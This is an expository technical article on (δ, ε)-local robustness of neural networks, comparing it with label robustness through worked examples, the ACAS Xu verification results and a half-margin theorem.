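# (δ, ε)-local robustness: bounding how far a neural network's outputs move under small input changes

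## What does a label-based robustness check test, and where does it fall short?

A neural network is (δ, ε)-locally robust at a particular input if no change to that input of size up to δ moves any of the network's outputs by ε or more. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proposed this property in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) as an improvement on an older check, which concerns only whether the network's predicted label stays the same. Most papers call the older property "local robustness", but the name "label robustness" distinguishes it from (δ, ε)-local robustness.

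### Networks, scores and labels

A neural network is a function that turns a list of n numbers into a list of m numbers. In an image classifier, the inputs are pixel values and each output is a score for one label, such as "cat" or "truck". The network is made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the result through an activation function. A very common one is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. Training sets the weights and biases using a finite set of examples, and good behaviour on those examples does not guarantee good behaviour on other inputs.

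Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, give a network small enough to work through by hand. With its two inputs written as a and b, it computes:

z1 = ReLU(a + b), z2 = ReLU(a − b)

z3 = ReLU(z1 + 3·z2), z4 = ReLU(−z1 + 2·z2)

y1 = z3, y2 = −2·z3 − z4

At the input (1, 0) the first layer gives z1 = 1 and z2 = 1, the second gives z3 = 4 and z4 = 1, and the outputs are y1 = 4 and y2 = −9. Most classifiers predict the label with the highest score, which here is label 1.

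Raw scores such as 4 and −9 are logits. Many classifiers convert them into softmax confidences by exponentiating each logit and dividing the exponentials by their sum, so the results are positive and sum to one. Logits of 2 and 1 become confidences of about 0.73 and 0.27. The conversion preserves the scores' order, so it never changes the predicted label.

### Small changes and adversarial examples

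A norm measures the size of an input change. Robustness research mostly uses the L∞ norm, the largest change in any single input. The check runs around a fixed point called the seed input. If the seed is (1, 0) and the input radius δ is 0.1, the allowed inputs are every (a, b) with a between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between −0.1 and 0.1. This region is called an L∞ ball, although it is a square. It includes the corner (1.1, −0.1) because neither input has moved by more than 0.1. Under the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes, the same corner is at distance 0.2 and falls outside the ball. For an image, an L∞ ball allows every pixel to change by up to δ at once.

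Such balls matter because of adversarial examples, which are slightly altered versions of correctly classified inputs that the network misclassifies. The alteration is often too faint for a person to notice. Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce a dashboard photograph in which turning one pixel green changes the network's classification from red traffic light to green. That alteration is tiny in pixel count but probably large in the L∞ norm, since the one pixel changes a great deal, so a check over a small L∞ ball would not cover it. Choosing a norm means deciding which inputs count as similar, and *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) points out that this is hard to do formally. For example, it is hard to specify whether an image is similar to a crop of itself, or whether two sentences are similar if they differ by one synonym. Small input changes can also occur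 without an attacker, and *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) lists sensor noise and uncleaned data among their ordinary sources.

### The definition, and two ways to test it

Write N(x) for the label that the network N gives to input x, and x0 for the seed input. N has label robustness at x0 with radius δ if

for every x: ‖x − x0‖ ≤ δ ⇒ N(x) = N(x0).

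The winning label's score must stay ahead of every other score throughout the ball. Part of this requirement's appeal, as Katz and colleagues explain, is that it makes sense for nearly any classifier, whereas engineers rarely have a precise specification of what a network should do.

Definitions of label robustness differ in which label they compare nearby labels with. Katz and colleagues use the network's own label at x0. Kwiatkowska and Zhang use the true label, as does *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026). A network that misclassifies x0 and gives all its neighbours the same wrong label passes under the first definition but fails under the second. Label robustness as Katz and colleagues define it is therefore evidence of consistency but not of correctness.

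An attack tests the property by searching the ball for an input with a different label. If it finds one, the property fails, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. The property may still fail if the attack finds nothing, since the search tried only some of the points. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes SoundnessBench, a set of test problems, some of which contain counterexamples built to be hard for standard attacks to find.

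A verifier checks the whole ball at once and can prove that it contains no counterexample. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) lists three possible results: robust, not robust (with a counterexample), or inconclusive. One way to prove robustness is to compute a lower bound, valid across the whole ball, on the gap between the correct label's logit and the largest other logit. If that bound is above zero, the label cannot change.

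Undecided checks are common enough to matter. A complete verifier always decides a check given enough time, but that time can grow exponentially with network size. An incomplete verifier is faster, but *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that it loses precision on deep networks. Ladner and colleagues report that the leading verifier in the 2026 competition left 2,994 of 60,000 label-robustness checks undecided after 1,000 seconds each, even on image classifiers trained to be certifiably robust.

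Verifiers also have bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and when tools disagree, any tool that reports a violation must provide a working counterexample. Eight of the thirteen entrants still had at least one wrong result or missing counterexample in the main track. The winner had one such error, and an early, unfinished tool had 955, by far the most.

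### A worked case: aircraft collision avoidance

The standard test bed for this research is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it when verification researchers began studying it. Its designers had stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying amount for certified aircraft hardware. A prototype replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

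There are 45 networks because each handles one combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds). The remaining five variables are the inputs to each network: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, whereas most classifiers choose the highest. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3 degrees per second. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers.

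The 2026 competition still included ACAS Xu as a benchmark, with 186 problems and a limit of 116 seconds each. Most of those problems encode hand-written safety rules, such as requiring a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. The label-robustness tests come from *Reluplex*, the paper in which Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced an early verifier for ReLU networks. They took one of the 45 networks, picked five arbitrary seed inputs and tried five values of δ at each, using the L∞ norm. In the table, "holds" means that Reluplex proved the advisory cannot change, and "fails" means that it found an input with a different advisory. Running times are in brackets, in seconds.

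| Seed input | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.075 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | holds (57) | holds (609) | fails (24) | fails (239) | fails (135) |
| Point 2 | holds (5) | holds (57) | holds (285) | holds (1,167) | holds (5,880) |
| Point 3 | holds (1) | holds (53) | holds (99) | holds (436) | holds (863) |
| Point 4 | holds (7) | holds (656) | fails (1,168) | fails (977) | fails (2) |
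| Point 5 | holds (6) | holds (221) | holds (1,331) | holds (4,344) | holds (14,560) |

At point 1, no change of up to 0.025 alters the advisory, but some change of up to 0.05 does. The largest radius at which the property holds, which Kwiatkowska and Zhang call the maximal safe radius, is therefore between 0.025 and 0.05, and the same is true at point 4. Repeatedly halving this interval would locate the radius as precisely as needed, but each halving requires another verifier run. At the other three points, the advisory stays the same under every change of up to 0.1, and perhaps under larger ones.

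The 25 runs took a little over nine hours, including about four for point 5 at δ = 0.1. A single δ for angles, distances and speeds is only sensible once all five inputs share a common scale, because 0.05 radians is nearly three degrees while 0.05 feet is just over half an inch.

### What the label check leaves out

In their follow-up paper, Katz and colleagues name two drawbacks of label robustness. One is that a proof at one point applies only to the box around that point, and the input space contains infinitely many other points. They suggest drawing seed inputs at random from a distribution that resembles real use, but expect this to help only partially. Such sampling can estimate how often the check passes, but it cannot prove anything about inputs outside the tested boxes. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) also gives this limitation as a reason to look for a different property.

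Geng and colleagues report that on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, certified neighbourhoods of the training images covered 0% of the test images. A new handwritten 1 can easily lie further from the nearest training image than that training image lies from its own adversarial examples, so any ball small enough to pass the check is too small to reach the new digit. When they instead certified regions defined by which ReLUs are active, coverage rose to as much as 84%. The 0% figure comes from one dataset of images with hundreds of pixels, and we can't assume it holds for a system with five inputs. If each of five inputs ranges over an interval of length 1, then 100,000 boxes with δ = 0.05 fill the whole space, and checking them all with Reluplex would take a long but finite time.

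Label robustness has another drawback, which filling the space would not fix. Suppose a network gives label A at one input and label B at another. If we place points less than δ apart along the straight line between them, two neighbouring points must have different labels, and label robustness fails at both. So no classifier that uses more than one label can pass the check everywhere along such a line, however small δ is and however good the network is.

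Each seed input needs its own δ, as Katz and colleagues observe. A point deep inside the region that should receive one label should tolerate large changes, but near a true boundary between two labels, even a tiny change may rightly alter the label. For example, an aircraft controller has to start advising a turn at some distance, so encounters a few feet on either side of that distance should get different advisories. Repeated halving finds the network's actual radius but can't show what the radius should be. The failure at point 1 might therefore be a defect, or point 1 might be near a legitimate boundary.

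How much this matters depends on the application. Image benchmarks commonly use one δ for every test picture. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the 2026 competition's problems use 2/255 or 8/255. This is reasonable as long as no real photograph of a cat is within 8/255 of an image that should be labeled "truck", which seems very likely. For a controller with continuous physical inputs, there is no such gap between inputs with different correct labels, so someone has to judge what δ is acceptable for each input.

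Katz and colleagues' broader requirement was that small input changes "should not cause major spikes in the network's output". A label change is an unreliable sign of a spike. Near a decision boundary, the top two scores are almost equal, so a tiny change in either can change the label. Scores can also move a lot without changing the label. In the small network worked through above, the second score ranges from −10.6 to −7.4 within 0.1 of the input (1, 0), but the predicted label stays the same. A check for sudden changes in the outputs should therefore measure something other than the label.

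## What exactly does (δ, ε)-local robustness require?

### From pairs of inputs to a single seed

Katz and colleagues had already compared outputs instead of labels at the end of the *Reluplex* paper. A network is ε-globally robust if, for any two inputs within δ of each other in the L∞ norm, every output for one input is within ε of the matching output for the other. Neither input is fixed, so one proof covers every pair of nearby inputs. Katz and colleagues could complete such proofs only for small networks.

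In a September 2017 follow-up paper, Katz and colleagues call this (δ, ε)-global robustness and use it within a chosen region of inputs. The same δ and ε apply to the whole region, and two inputs on either side of a label boundary need only have similar scores. The proof is much harder, though. Using two copies of the network doubles the number of variables and ReLUs. Over a large region, fewer ReLUs are always active or always inactive, so the verifier has more cases to try. At the time, Reluplex could check label robustness on networks with several hundred units, but global robustness only on networks with a few dozen, which ruled out the 300-ReLU ACAS Xu networks.

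(δ, ε)-local robustness is a compromise that still compares the network's outputs on two inputs but fixes one of them at the seed. A single run of the network gives the outputs at the seed, so the verifier needs only one copy of the network. Like label robustness, however, (δ, ε)-local robustness covers only inputs near the seed.

### The definition

Write C(N, x, ℓ) for the output that the network N gives to label ℓ at input x. Katz and colleagues call this value the network's "confidence", but they mean the raw score and not a softmax confidence. N is (δ, ε)-locally robust at the seed input x0 if

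for every x: ‖x − x0‖ < δ ⇒ for every label ℓ: |C(N, x, ℓ) − C(N, x0, ℓ)| < ε.

(δ, ε)-local robustness requires every output to stay within ε of its value at the seed for every input in the ball. This limit applies to both increases and decreases, and to the scores of all labels, not just the winner's. The formula doesn't depend on which label wins, so it applies equally well to outputs that are not labels.

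The paper's definition has a strict "<" on the input side, but the encoding that Katz and colleagues give to Reluplex has "≤". Reluplex searches for an x with ‖x − x0‖ ≤ δ at which some output has changed by ε or more, and the property holds if no such x exists. The two versions differ only when an output change reaches exactly ε at the edge of the ball and stays below ε inside it. Suppose an output changes by exactly as much as the input, and δ and ε are both 0.3. Every input strictly inside the ball changes the output by less than 0.3, so the printed definition holds. At the edge the change is exactly 0.3, so the encoded version fails. The difference hardly matters in practice. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic and corrects its calculations only when the accumulated rounding error exceeds one millionth, so it cannot reliably tell a change of exactly ε from one slightly smaller. Everything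 below uses "≤", as the encoding does.

### The worst-case deviation

The property has a simpler form. Let the worst-case deviation ω(δ) be the largest change in any single output over the whole ball:

ω(δ) = max |Nᵢ(x) − Nᵢ(x0)|, over all x with ‖x − x0‖ ≤ δ and all outputs i.

Then N is (δ, ε)-locally robust at x0 exactly when ω(δ) < ε.

Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, had defined the same quantity a month earlier under the name "maximum sensitivity". They wanted to find every output a network could produce from a given set of inputs. Their method covers the set with boxes, runs the network at the centre of each box, and widens each result by the maximum sensitivity. Earlier researchers had mostly defined sensitivity as an average over inputs. Xiang and colleagues point out that an average cannot prove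 safety, because it can be small even when a few inputs cause very large changes.

ω(δ) is zero at δ = 0 and never falls as δ grows, because a larger ball contains every smaller one. A network that passes with one pair of numbers therefore also passes with any smaller δ or any larger ε. A yes/no answer from a verifier shows only whether the curve is below one height at one radius. For one ACAS Xu network with δ = 0.018, Katz and colleagues proved the property at their first test point for ε = 0.03 and found violations for 0.01 and 0.02. So ω(0.018) at that point is at least 0.02 and less than 0.03, but these results leave the curve at larger radii unknown.

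Mathematicians have long used a similar curve, the modulus of continuity, which gives the largest output change between any two inputs in a domain that are at most a given distance apart. *Beyond Lipschitz* (2026) proposes it as a general measure of robustness that depends on the size of the input change. *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (2025) estimates local versions by sampling. Sampling gives only a lower bound on ω(δ), so it can't prove robustness, and neither can a failed attack.

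### A worked example

The following network has one input, two ReLUs and two outputs, and the seed is x0 = 0:

h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(x − 0.5)

y1 = 2 + h1 − 4·h2, y2 = 1 + 0.5·h1

At the seed, both ReLUs give zero, so y1 = 2 and y2 = 1. Any negative input also leaves both at zero, so the outputs change only when the input is positive.

| x | h1 | h2 | y1 | y2 | Change in y1 | Change in y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
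| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 2.25 | 1.125 | +0.25 | +0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 2 | 1.333 | 0 | +0.333 |
| 5/6 | 0.833 | 0.333 | 1.5 | 1.417 | −0.5 | +0.417 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −1 | +0.5 |

For x between 0 and 0.5, only h1 is active and y1 = 2 + x, so y1 changes by x and y2 by half as much. The largest change in the ball is at its right-hand edge, x = δ, so ω(δ) = δ.

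Past x = 0.5, h2 is active too, and y1 = 2 + x − 4(x − 0.5) = 4 − 3x. y1 falls three times as fast as it rose, returning to its starting value of 2 at x = 2/3 and reaching 0.5 below it at x = 5/6. Between x = 0.5 and x = 5/6, neither output is more than 0.5 from its value at the seed. The ball still contains x = 0.5, where y1 differs from its seed value by 0.5, so ω(δ) stays at 0.5.

Beyond 5/6, the fall in y1 is the largest change anywhere in the ball. It equals 2 − (4 − 3x) = 3x − 2, while y2 has changed by at most 0.5. Altogether:

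- ω(δ) = δ for δ from 0 to 0.5
- ω(δ) = 0.5 for δ from 0.5 to 5/6
- ω(δ) = 3δ − 2 for δ from 5/6 to 1

With ε = 0.5, the property holds for every δ below 0.5 and fails for every δ of 0.5 or more. With ε = 0.51, it holds for every δ below about 0.837. Raising the tolerance by 2% therefore increases the permitted radius by about two-thirds, which no single test at either tolerance would show.

The definition compares each input only with the seed. One input can raise an output by almost ε while another lowers it by almost ε, so the output can differ by nearly 2ε between two points in the ball. For example, y1 falls from 2.5 to 1.5 between x = 0.5 and x = 5/6, yet the network passes with δ = 5/6 and ε = 0.51. Halving the tolerance to ε/2 limits the difference between any two points in the ball to ε.

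Finding ω(δ) exactly is harder in a real network. The method of Xiang and colleagues works one layer at a time, finding the largest change in any unit of a layer and then assuming that every unit in that layer can change by that much. In the worked network with δ = 0.5, h1 can change by 0.5 and h2 cannot change at all. The method allows both to change by 0.5 in either direction, which gives y1 a possible change of 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.5, five times the true value. If this overestimate is below ε, the property holds, but if it is above ε, the property may or may not hold.

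### Why continuity is not enough

The definition looks a lot like the textbook definition of continuity, which also has a δ for the input and an ε for the output. A network is continuous at x0 if

for every ε > 0 there is some δ > 0 such that, for every x: ‖x − x0‖ < δ ⇒ every output changes by less than ε.

Continuity lets δ be chosen after ε and made as small as necessary. Every ReLU network is continuous at every input, because weighted sums and the ReLU function are continuous and chaining continuous functions gives a continuous function. Continuity therefore can't distinguish a well-behaved ReLU network from a badly behaved one. Take y = 1,000,000 · ReLU(x) with seed 0. For ε = 0.1, a δ of one ten-millionth works, but increasing the input by 0.01 raises the output by 10,000. (δ, ε)-local robustness fixes both numbers in advance, and this network fails it for δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1.

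*ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) proves that if a continuous network gives the correct label a strictly higher score than any other at some point, it also predicts correctly throughout some neighbourhood of that point, though the neighbourhood might be far too small to matter.

A function can also satisfy the property for a particular δ and ε without being continuous. For example, a lookup table whose entries jump by 0.05 from one cell to the next is discontinuous, but it can still satisfy the property with ε = 0.1 at a seed near a jump.

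*Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) defines robustness as continuity for recurrent networks, which process sequences and, in that paper's model, may never halt on some inputs. These networks are not guaranteed to be continuous, so continuity is a real requirement. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, calls a network "ε-δ-continuous" at the seed if it satisfies the fixed-number property. This differs from ordinary continuity because it concerns only one chosen pair of numbers.

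### What the definition leaves open

How strict a given ε is depends on the scale of the outputs. Katz and colleagues use raw scores, which have no natural scale. If we multiply every weight and bias in the last layer by 10, the predicted labels stay the same but ω(δ) becomes ten times larger. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) allows an output change of 10 for networks whose scores it limits to between −100 and 100. The same tolerance would be useless for the worked network above, where no output moves by more than 1 for δ up to 1.

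Softmax confidences have a fixed scale, but using them can also change the shape of the curve of worst-case deviation against δ. In the worked network, the confidence in label 1 is 0.731 at the seed, 0.777 at x = 0.5, 0.521 at x = 5/6 and 0.378 at x = 1. The worst-case deviation in scores is the same at δ = 0.5 and δ = 5/6, but in confidences it rises from about 0.05 to 0.21. The two measures can also disagree on whether a check passes: if every score rises by 5, the confidences don't change, but a check on the scores with ε = 1 fails.

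Outputs can also be physical quantities, and ε then has the same unit as the output. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) applies the property to a network that locates the centre of a path in a camera image. There, ε is a distance in the image, which an engineer can relate to how far off course a vehicle might steer.

Another choice is how to combine the changes in several outputs. Katz and colleagues require each output to change by less than ε, which is the same as requiring the L∞ norm of the changes to be less than ε. A definition could instead use the L1 norm or the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. At x = 1 in the worked network, the changes are 1 and 0.5, so the three norms are 1, 1.5 and about 1.12. The norms can differ much more when there are many outputs. If each of 1,000 scores changes by 0.01,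 the L∞ norm is 0.01 and the L1 norm is 10.

The L∞ norm is practical because a verifier can express it with linear inequalities. Wurm notes that only L1 and L∞ in the usual family of norms allow this, whereas the Euclidean norm leads to harder, quadratic constraints. The L∞ norm also lets the verifier check each output separately, but one ε has to suit every output. If one output is in metres and another in degrees, they need separate tolerances or a common scale.

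Some definitions check only one output. *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Akshay and colleagues, 2025) limits the change in softmax confidence for the label that the network predicts at the seed. With two labels, this also limits the change in the other confidence, because the two sum to one, but with three labels the other two can change while the first stays the same. If confidences of 60%, 40% and 0% became 60%, 0% and 40%, the network would pass this check but fail one that allowed each output to change by at most 30 percentage points.

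### A robust network can be wrong

Like label robustness, the property shows that a network is consistent, not that it is correct, because it compares the network only with its own output at the seed. A network that ignores its input and always gives the same scores has ω(δ) = 0 for every δ, so it passes at every seed with every positive ε. On a test set with ten equally common labels, it would be right 10% of the time.

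Such a check can miss an error like one found in the ACAS Xu networks. In the *Reluplex* paper, Katz and colleagues tested the networks against hand-written rules and found an input where one network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to reproduce. The test revealed the error because the rule specified which advisories were acceptable. A robustness check at the same input would have compared the network's outputs only with its own outputs at nearby inputs.

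Casadio and colleagues argue against comparing nearby outputs with the correct answer instead, at least for training. Their training method gives one weight to accuracy and another to robustness, and comparing with the true label mixes the two, because it penalises steady but wrong outputs as if they lacked robustness. Keeping them separate seems right for testing too, since a failure then has a clear meaning, but a robustness result is then of little use without a separate measure of accuracy. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) found in one experiment on handwritten digits that training for the property made networks satisfy it much more often but lowered their accuracy.

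Together, the two kinds of evidence can bound the network's error on nearby inputs. Suppose the network's output at the seed is within a of the correct value, and the correct value itself changes by at most b within the ball. If the network is (δ, ε)-locally robust at the seed, its error anywhere in the ball is less than a + b + ε. With a = 0.05, b = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the error is below 0.35. Robustness provides only ε, while a has to come from test data and b from knowledge of the task.

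The same reasoning shows that a very small tolerance can force a network to be wrong. If the correct value changes by 0.2 between the seed and a nearby input, but the network's output must change by less than 0.1 to pass, then the network's errors at those two inputs must add up to more than 0.1.

### Other names and letters

The property's most common other name is "standard robustness", which Casadio and colleagues, including Guy Katz, introduced in 2021. They also swapped Katz and colleagues' original letters, which match the textbook definition of continuity. They used ε for the size of the input change, as papers on adversarial attacks usually do, and δ for the output. Most later papers have done the same, including *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026), which calls the property "ε-δ-robustness".

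| Source | Name | Input radius | Output tolerance | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | (δ, ε)-local robustness | δ | ε | every raw output |
| Casadio and colleagues | standard robustness | ε | δ | all outputs, any distance |
| Wurm | ε-δ-standard robustness | ε | δ | all outputs, any distance |
| *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* | standard local robustness | ε | δ | position of the path centre, L∞ norm |
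| *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* | standard robustness | ε | δ | all outputs, L∞ norm |
| Affeldt and colleagues | ε-δ-robustness | ε | δ | all outputs, L∞ norm |
| Afzal and colleagues | smoothness | ε | τ | softmax confidence of the seed's label, from 0 to 100 |

Casadio and colleagues use ε for the input radius and δ for the output tolerance, setting ε = 0.1 and δ = 10. When a paper writes the two numbers as a pair, the input radius usually comes first, so the order is a safer guide than the letters. Several of these definitions also allow the output to change by exactly the tolerance, which makes the condition ω(δ) ≤ ε.

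Afzal and colleagues use "standard local robustness" to mean label robustness, while the path-finding paper uses it to mean the output property. Afzal and colleagues' smoothness is a one-output version of (δ, ε)-local robustness, because its τ is the same for every input in the ball, however close that input is to the seed. They present smoothness as a simplified case of Lipschitz continuity, which instead limits the output change in proportion to the input change.

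## What does the output check show that a label check misses, and does either imply the other?

### Four hypothetical digits

Casadio and colleagues compare the two checks using two imagined handwritten digits and made-up softmax confidences. The network gives one image an 85% chance of being a 7 and the other, which is harder to read, a 51% chance. Each image then undergoes a small change, with two possible outcomes. The table uses a tolerance ε of 10 percentage points and the assumption that confidence shifts only between 7 and 9.

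| Confidence in 7 | Predicted label | Label robustness | Output check, ε = 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% → 83% | stays 7 | not violated | not violated |
| 85% → 45% | becomes 9 | violated | violated |
| 51% → 49% | becomes 9 | violated | not violated |
| 51% → 91% | stays 7 | not violated | violated |

Any tolerance above 2 points and up to 40 gives the same results. "Not violated" refers only to the one nearby input described, not to the whole ball.

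The two checks agree on the clear image, but on the unclear one each can fail when the other passes. If confidence falls from 51% to 49%, the label changes and the label check fails, although the network's confidence has barely moved. If confidence rises from 51% to 91%, the label check passes despite the 40-point jump. Casadio and colleagues count the first case as a false alarm and the second as a missed fault, and conclude that the two checks differ only on images where the network has low confidence.

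### Measured disagreements

An image from Afzal and colleagues contradicts that conclusion. Their network, trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, labels one picture "ship" with 96.17% confidence. A change of at most 16/255 to each pixel value lowers that confidence to 22.21%, but "ship" is still the top label. They class the original picture as label-robust at this radius. A picture of a horse gives a similar result, with confidence falling from 97.72% to 27.85%.

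The label can remain "ship" at only 22.21% because CIFAR-10 has ten labels. The other nine share the remaining 77.79%, an average of less than 9% each, so none of them has to exceed 22.21%. The top label needs at least 50% when there are two labels, but can have just over 10% when there are ten. In the imagined example where the 7 fell from 85% to 45%, the label changed because all 40 percentage points went to one other label.

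On another horse picture, the same network's confidence in "horse" fell from 85.64% to 20.42%, and "deer" took the lead with 24.13%. The network was then about as unsure as it was about the altered ship. The label check passes on the ship but fails on this horse, because "deer" leads "horse" by less than four points. An output check with any tolerance up to 65 points fails on both. The radius of 16/255 is the largest that Afzal and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 and twice the larger radius in the 2026 competition's problems, so such steep falls may be rarer at the usual radii.

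The two checks can also disagree in the opposite way, with labels changing while confidences barely move. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, trained the last layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier for only 50 steps. It was right 79.3% of the time, but its average confidence was 25.5%. They applied six mild changes to each test image, including a two-degree rotation and JPEG compression. The label changed in about 9% of trials. Their scores imply that the largest change in any single confidence averaged no more than about 3.5 percentage points.

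### The half-margin theorem

The outputs determine the label, so a tight enough bound on how far the outputs move also keeps the label from changing. How tight the bound must be depends on the margin, which is the winning output minus the runner-up at the seed.

Let w be the winning label at the seed input x0, and let m be the margin. If the network is (δ, ε)-locally robust at x0 and ε ≤ m/2, then w wins at every input in the ball.

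To prove this, take any input x in the ball and any other label j. The winner has fallen by less than ε and the rival has risen by less than ε:

N_w(x) > N_w(x0) − ε

N_j(x) < N_j(x0) + ε

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

N_w(x) − N_j(x) > N_w(x0) − N_j(x0) − 2ε ≥ m − 2ε ≥ 0.

So w is still ahead of j, and the same holds for every other label. If a definition allows the outputs to change by exactly ε, then ε must be strictly below m/2 to rule out a tie.

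*Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this for networks whose outputs never change by more than their inputs do. Such a network keeps its label within a radius of half the margin. Kalita and Singh prove the result in reverse, showing that if the label changes, the change in the winning output and the largest change in any other output must add up to at least the margin.

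If ε is more than half the gap between the top two scores, the output check does not guarantee that the label stays the same. With scores of 2 and 1 and ε = 0.51, the top score could fall to 1.495 while the other rose to 1.505, which would change the label.

The factor of one half is specific to the L∞ norm, which limits each output separately. Under a Euclidean limit, two outputs cannot both change by the full amount, and the proof in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) shows that the gap between them can shrink by at most √2 times the limit. A tolerance of up to about 71% of the margin is therefore enough to keep the label unchanged. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) gives the multiplier for every Lp norm as 2^((p−1)/p). For the L1 norm the multiplier is 1, so the tolerance can be as large as the whole margin.

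### What the theorem requires in practice

Affeldt and colleagues write that local robustness can be used to avoid misclassifying images after a few pixels change. This works only when the output tolerance ε is small enough relative to the image's margin.

Katz and colleagues proved (δ, ε)-local robustness at all five of their ACAS Xu test points for δ = 0.018 and ε = 0.03. ACAS Xu picks the advisory with the lowest score, so the result guarantees an unchanged advisory at a test point only if the two lowest scores there differ by at least 0.06, which is twice ε.

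Casadio and colleagues allowed each score to change by up to 10, which guarantees an unchanged label only when the top score leads the next by more than 20. One of their trained networks passed the output check on all 200 test images but the label check on only 34% of them. Their label check uses the true label, so an image that the network misclassifies without any input change also fails it.

In the imagined digits, no other label can have more than 15% for the clear image, so its margin is at least 70 points and any tolerance up to 35 points protects its label. If the unclear image has 51% for 7 and 49% for 9, its margin is 2 points, and only a tolerance of 1 point or less protects its label. As a seed approaches a label boundary, its margin and the tolerance that would protect its label both shrink to zero.

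A large margin at an input does not guarantee a stable label either, because an ordinary network can lose that margin within a very short distance (*Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026). Scaling up the last layer, for instance, enlarges the margin and the worst-case deviation by the same factor, so the label is no more robust.

### Where the label changes in the worked network

The theorem can be conservative, as the network from the worked example shows. Its outputs are y1 = 2 + h1 − 4·h2 and y2 = 1 + 0.5·h1. At the seed x = 0 they equal 2 and 1, so the margin is 1 and the theorem requires ε ≤ 0.5. The worst-case deviation is below 0.5 only for δ below 0.5, so the theorem guarantees label 1 only in that range.

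For x between 0.5 and 1, y1 = 4 − 3x and y2 = 1 + 0.5x. These are equal when 3 = 3.5x, which gives x = 6/7, or about 0.857. Both outputs are then 10/7, and the label changes to 2 for larger x. The network is therefore label-robust for every δ below 6/7, but it fails the output check with ε = 0.5 for δ between 0.5 and 6/7.

Most of the shortfall comes from a rise in the winning output. At x = 0.5, y1 has risen by 0.5, the full tolerance, but the gap between the outputs has widened from 1 to 1.25. The rest comes from the theorem's assumption that the winning output falls and the rival output rises by equal amounts. At x = 6/7, y1 has fallen by 4/7 and y2 has risen by 3/7. These changes add up to exactly the margin, as Kalita and Singh's version requires, but the fall in y1 alone exceeds the tolerance of 0.5.

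With a larger tolerance, the network can instead pass the output check and fail the label check. For δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.75, the worst-case deviation is 0.7, so the output check passes even though the label already changes at 6/7.

### An unchanged label puts no limit on the outputs

The converse of the theorem would say that if the label never changes, the outputs stay within some tolerance. It fails for every tolerance, however large. Consider a network with the two outputs

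y1 = g(x) + 1 and y2 = g(x),

where g is any function that a network can compute. The first output is always ahead by exactly 1, so label 1 wins everywhere and the network is label-robust at every seed for every δ.

The outputs themselves can change by any amount. For any δ and ε, a steep enough g fails the output check, for example a large multiple of ReLU(x) with the seed at 0.

Adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax confidences unchanged. Confidences can still change a lot while the label stays the same, as in the ship example, but no confidence can change by more than 100 percentage points.

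### Only differences between outputs settle the label

The worst-case deviation measures how far outputs move but not in which direction. Suppose two networks both score label 1 at 2 and label 2 at 1 at the seed, and every score moves by 0.6 at some nearby input. In one network, both scores fall, to 1.4 and 0.4, and the predicted label is still 1. In the other, label 1's score falls to 1.4 and label 2's rises to 1.6, so the predicted label changes to 2. Even a complete list of how far each output moved would be the same for both networks.

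The label stays the same throughout the ball if and only if the difference between the predicted class's output and each other class's output stays above zero. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) notes that the best possible bounds on these differences are enough to decide label robustness exactly, without bounds on the individual outputs.

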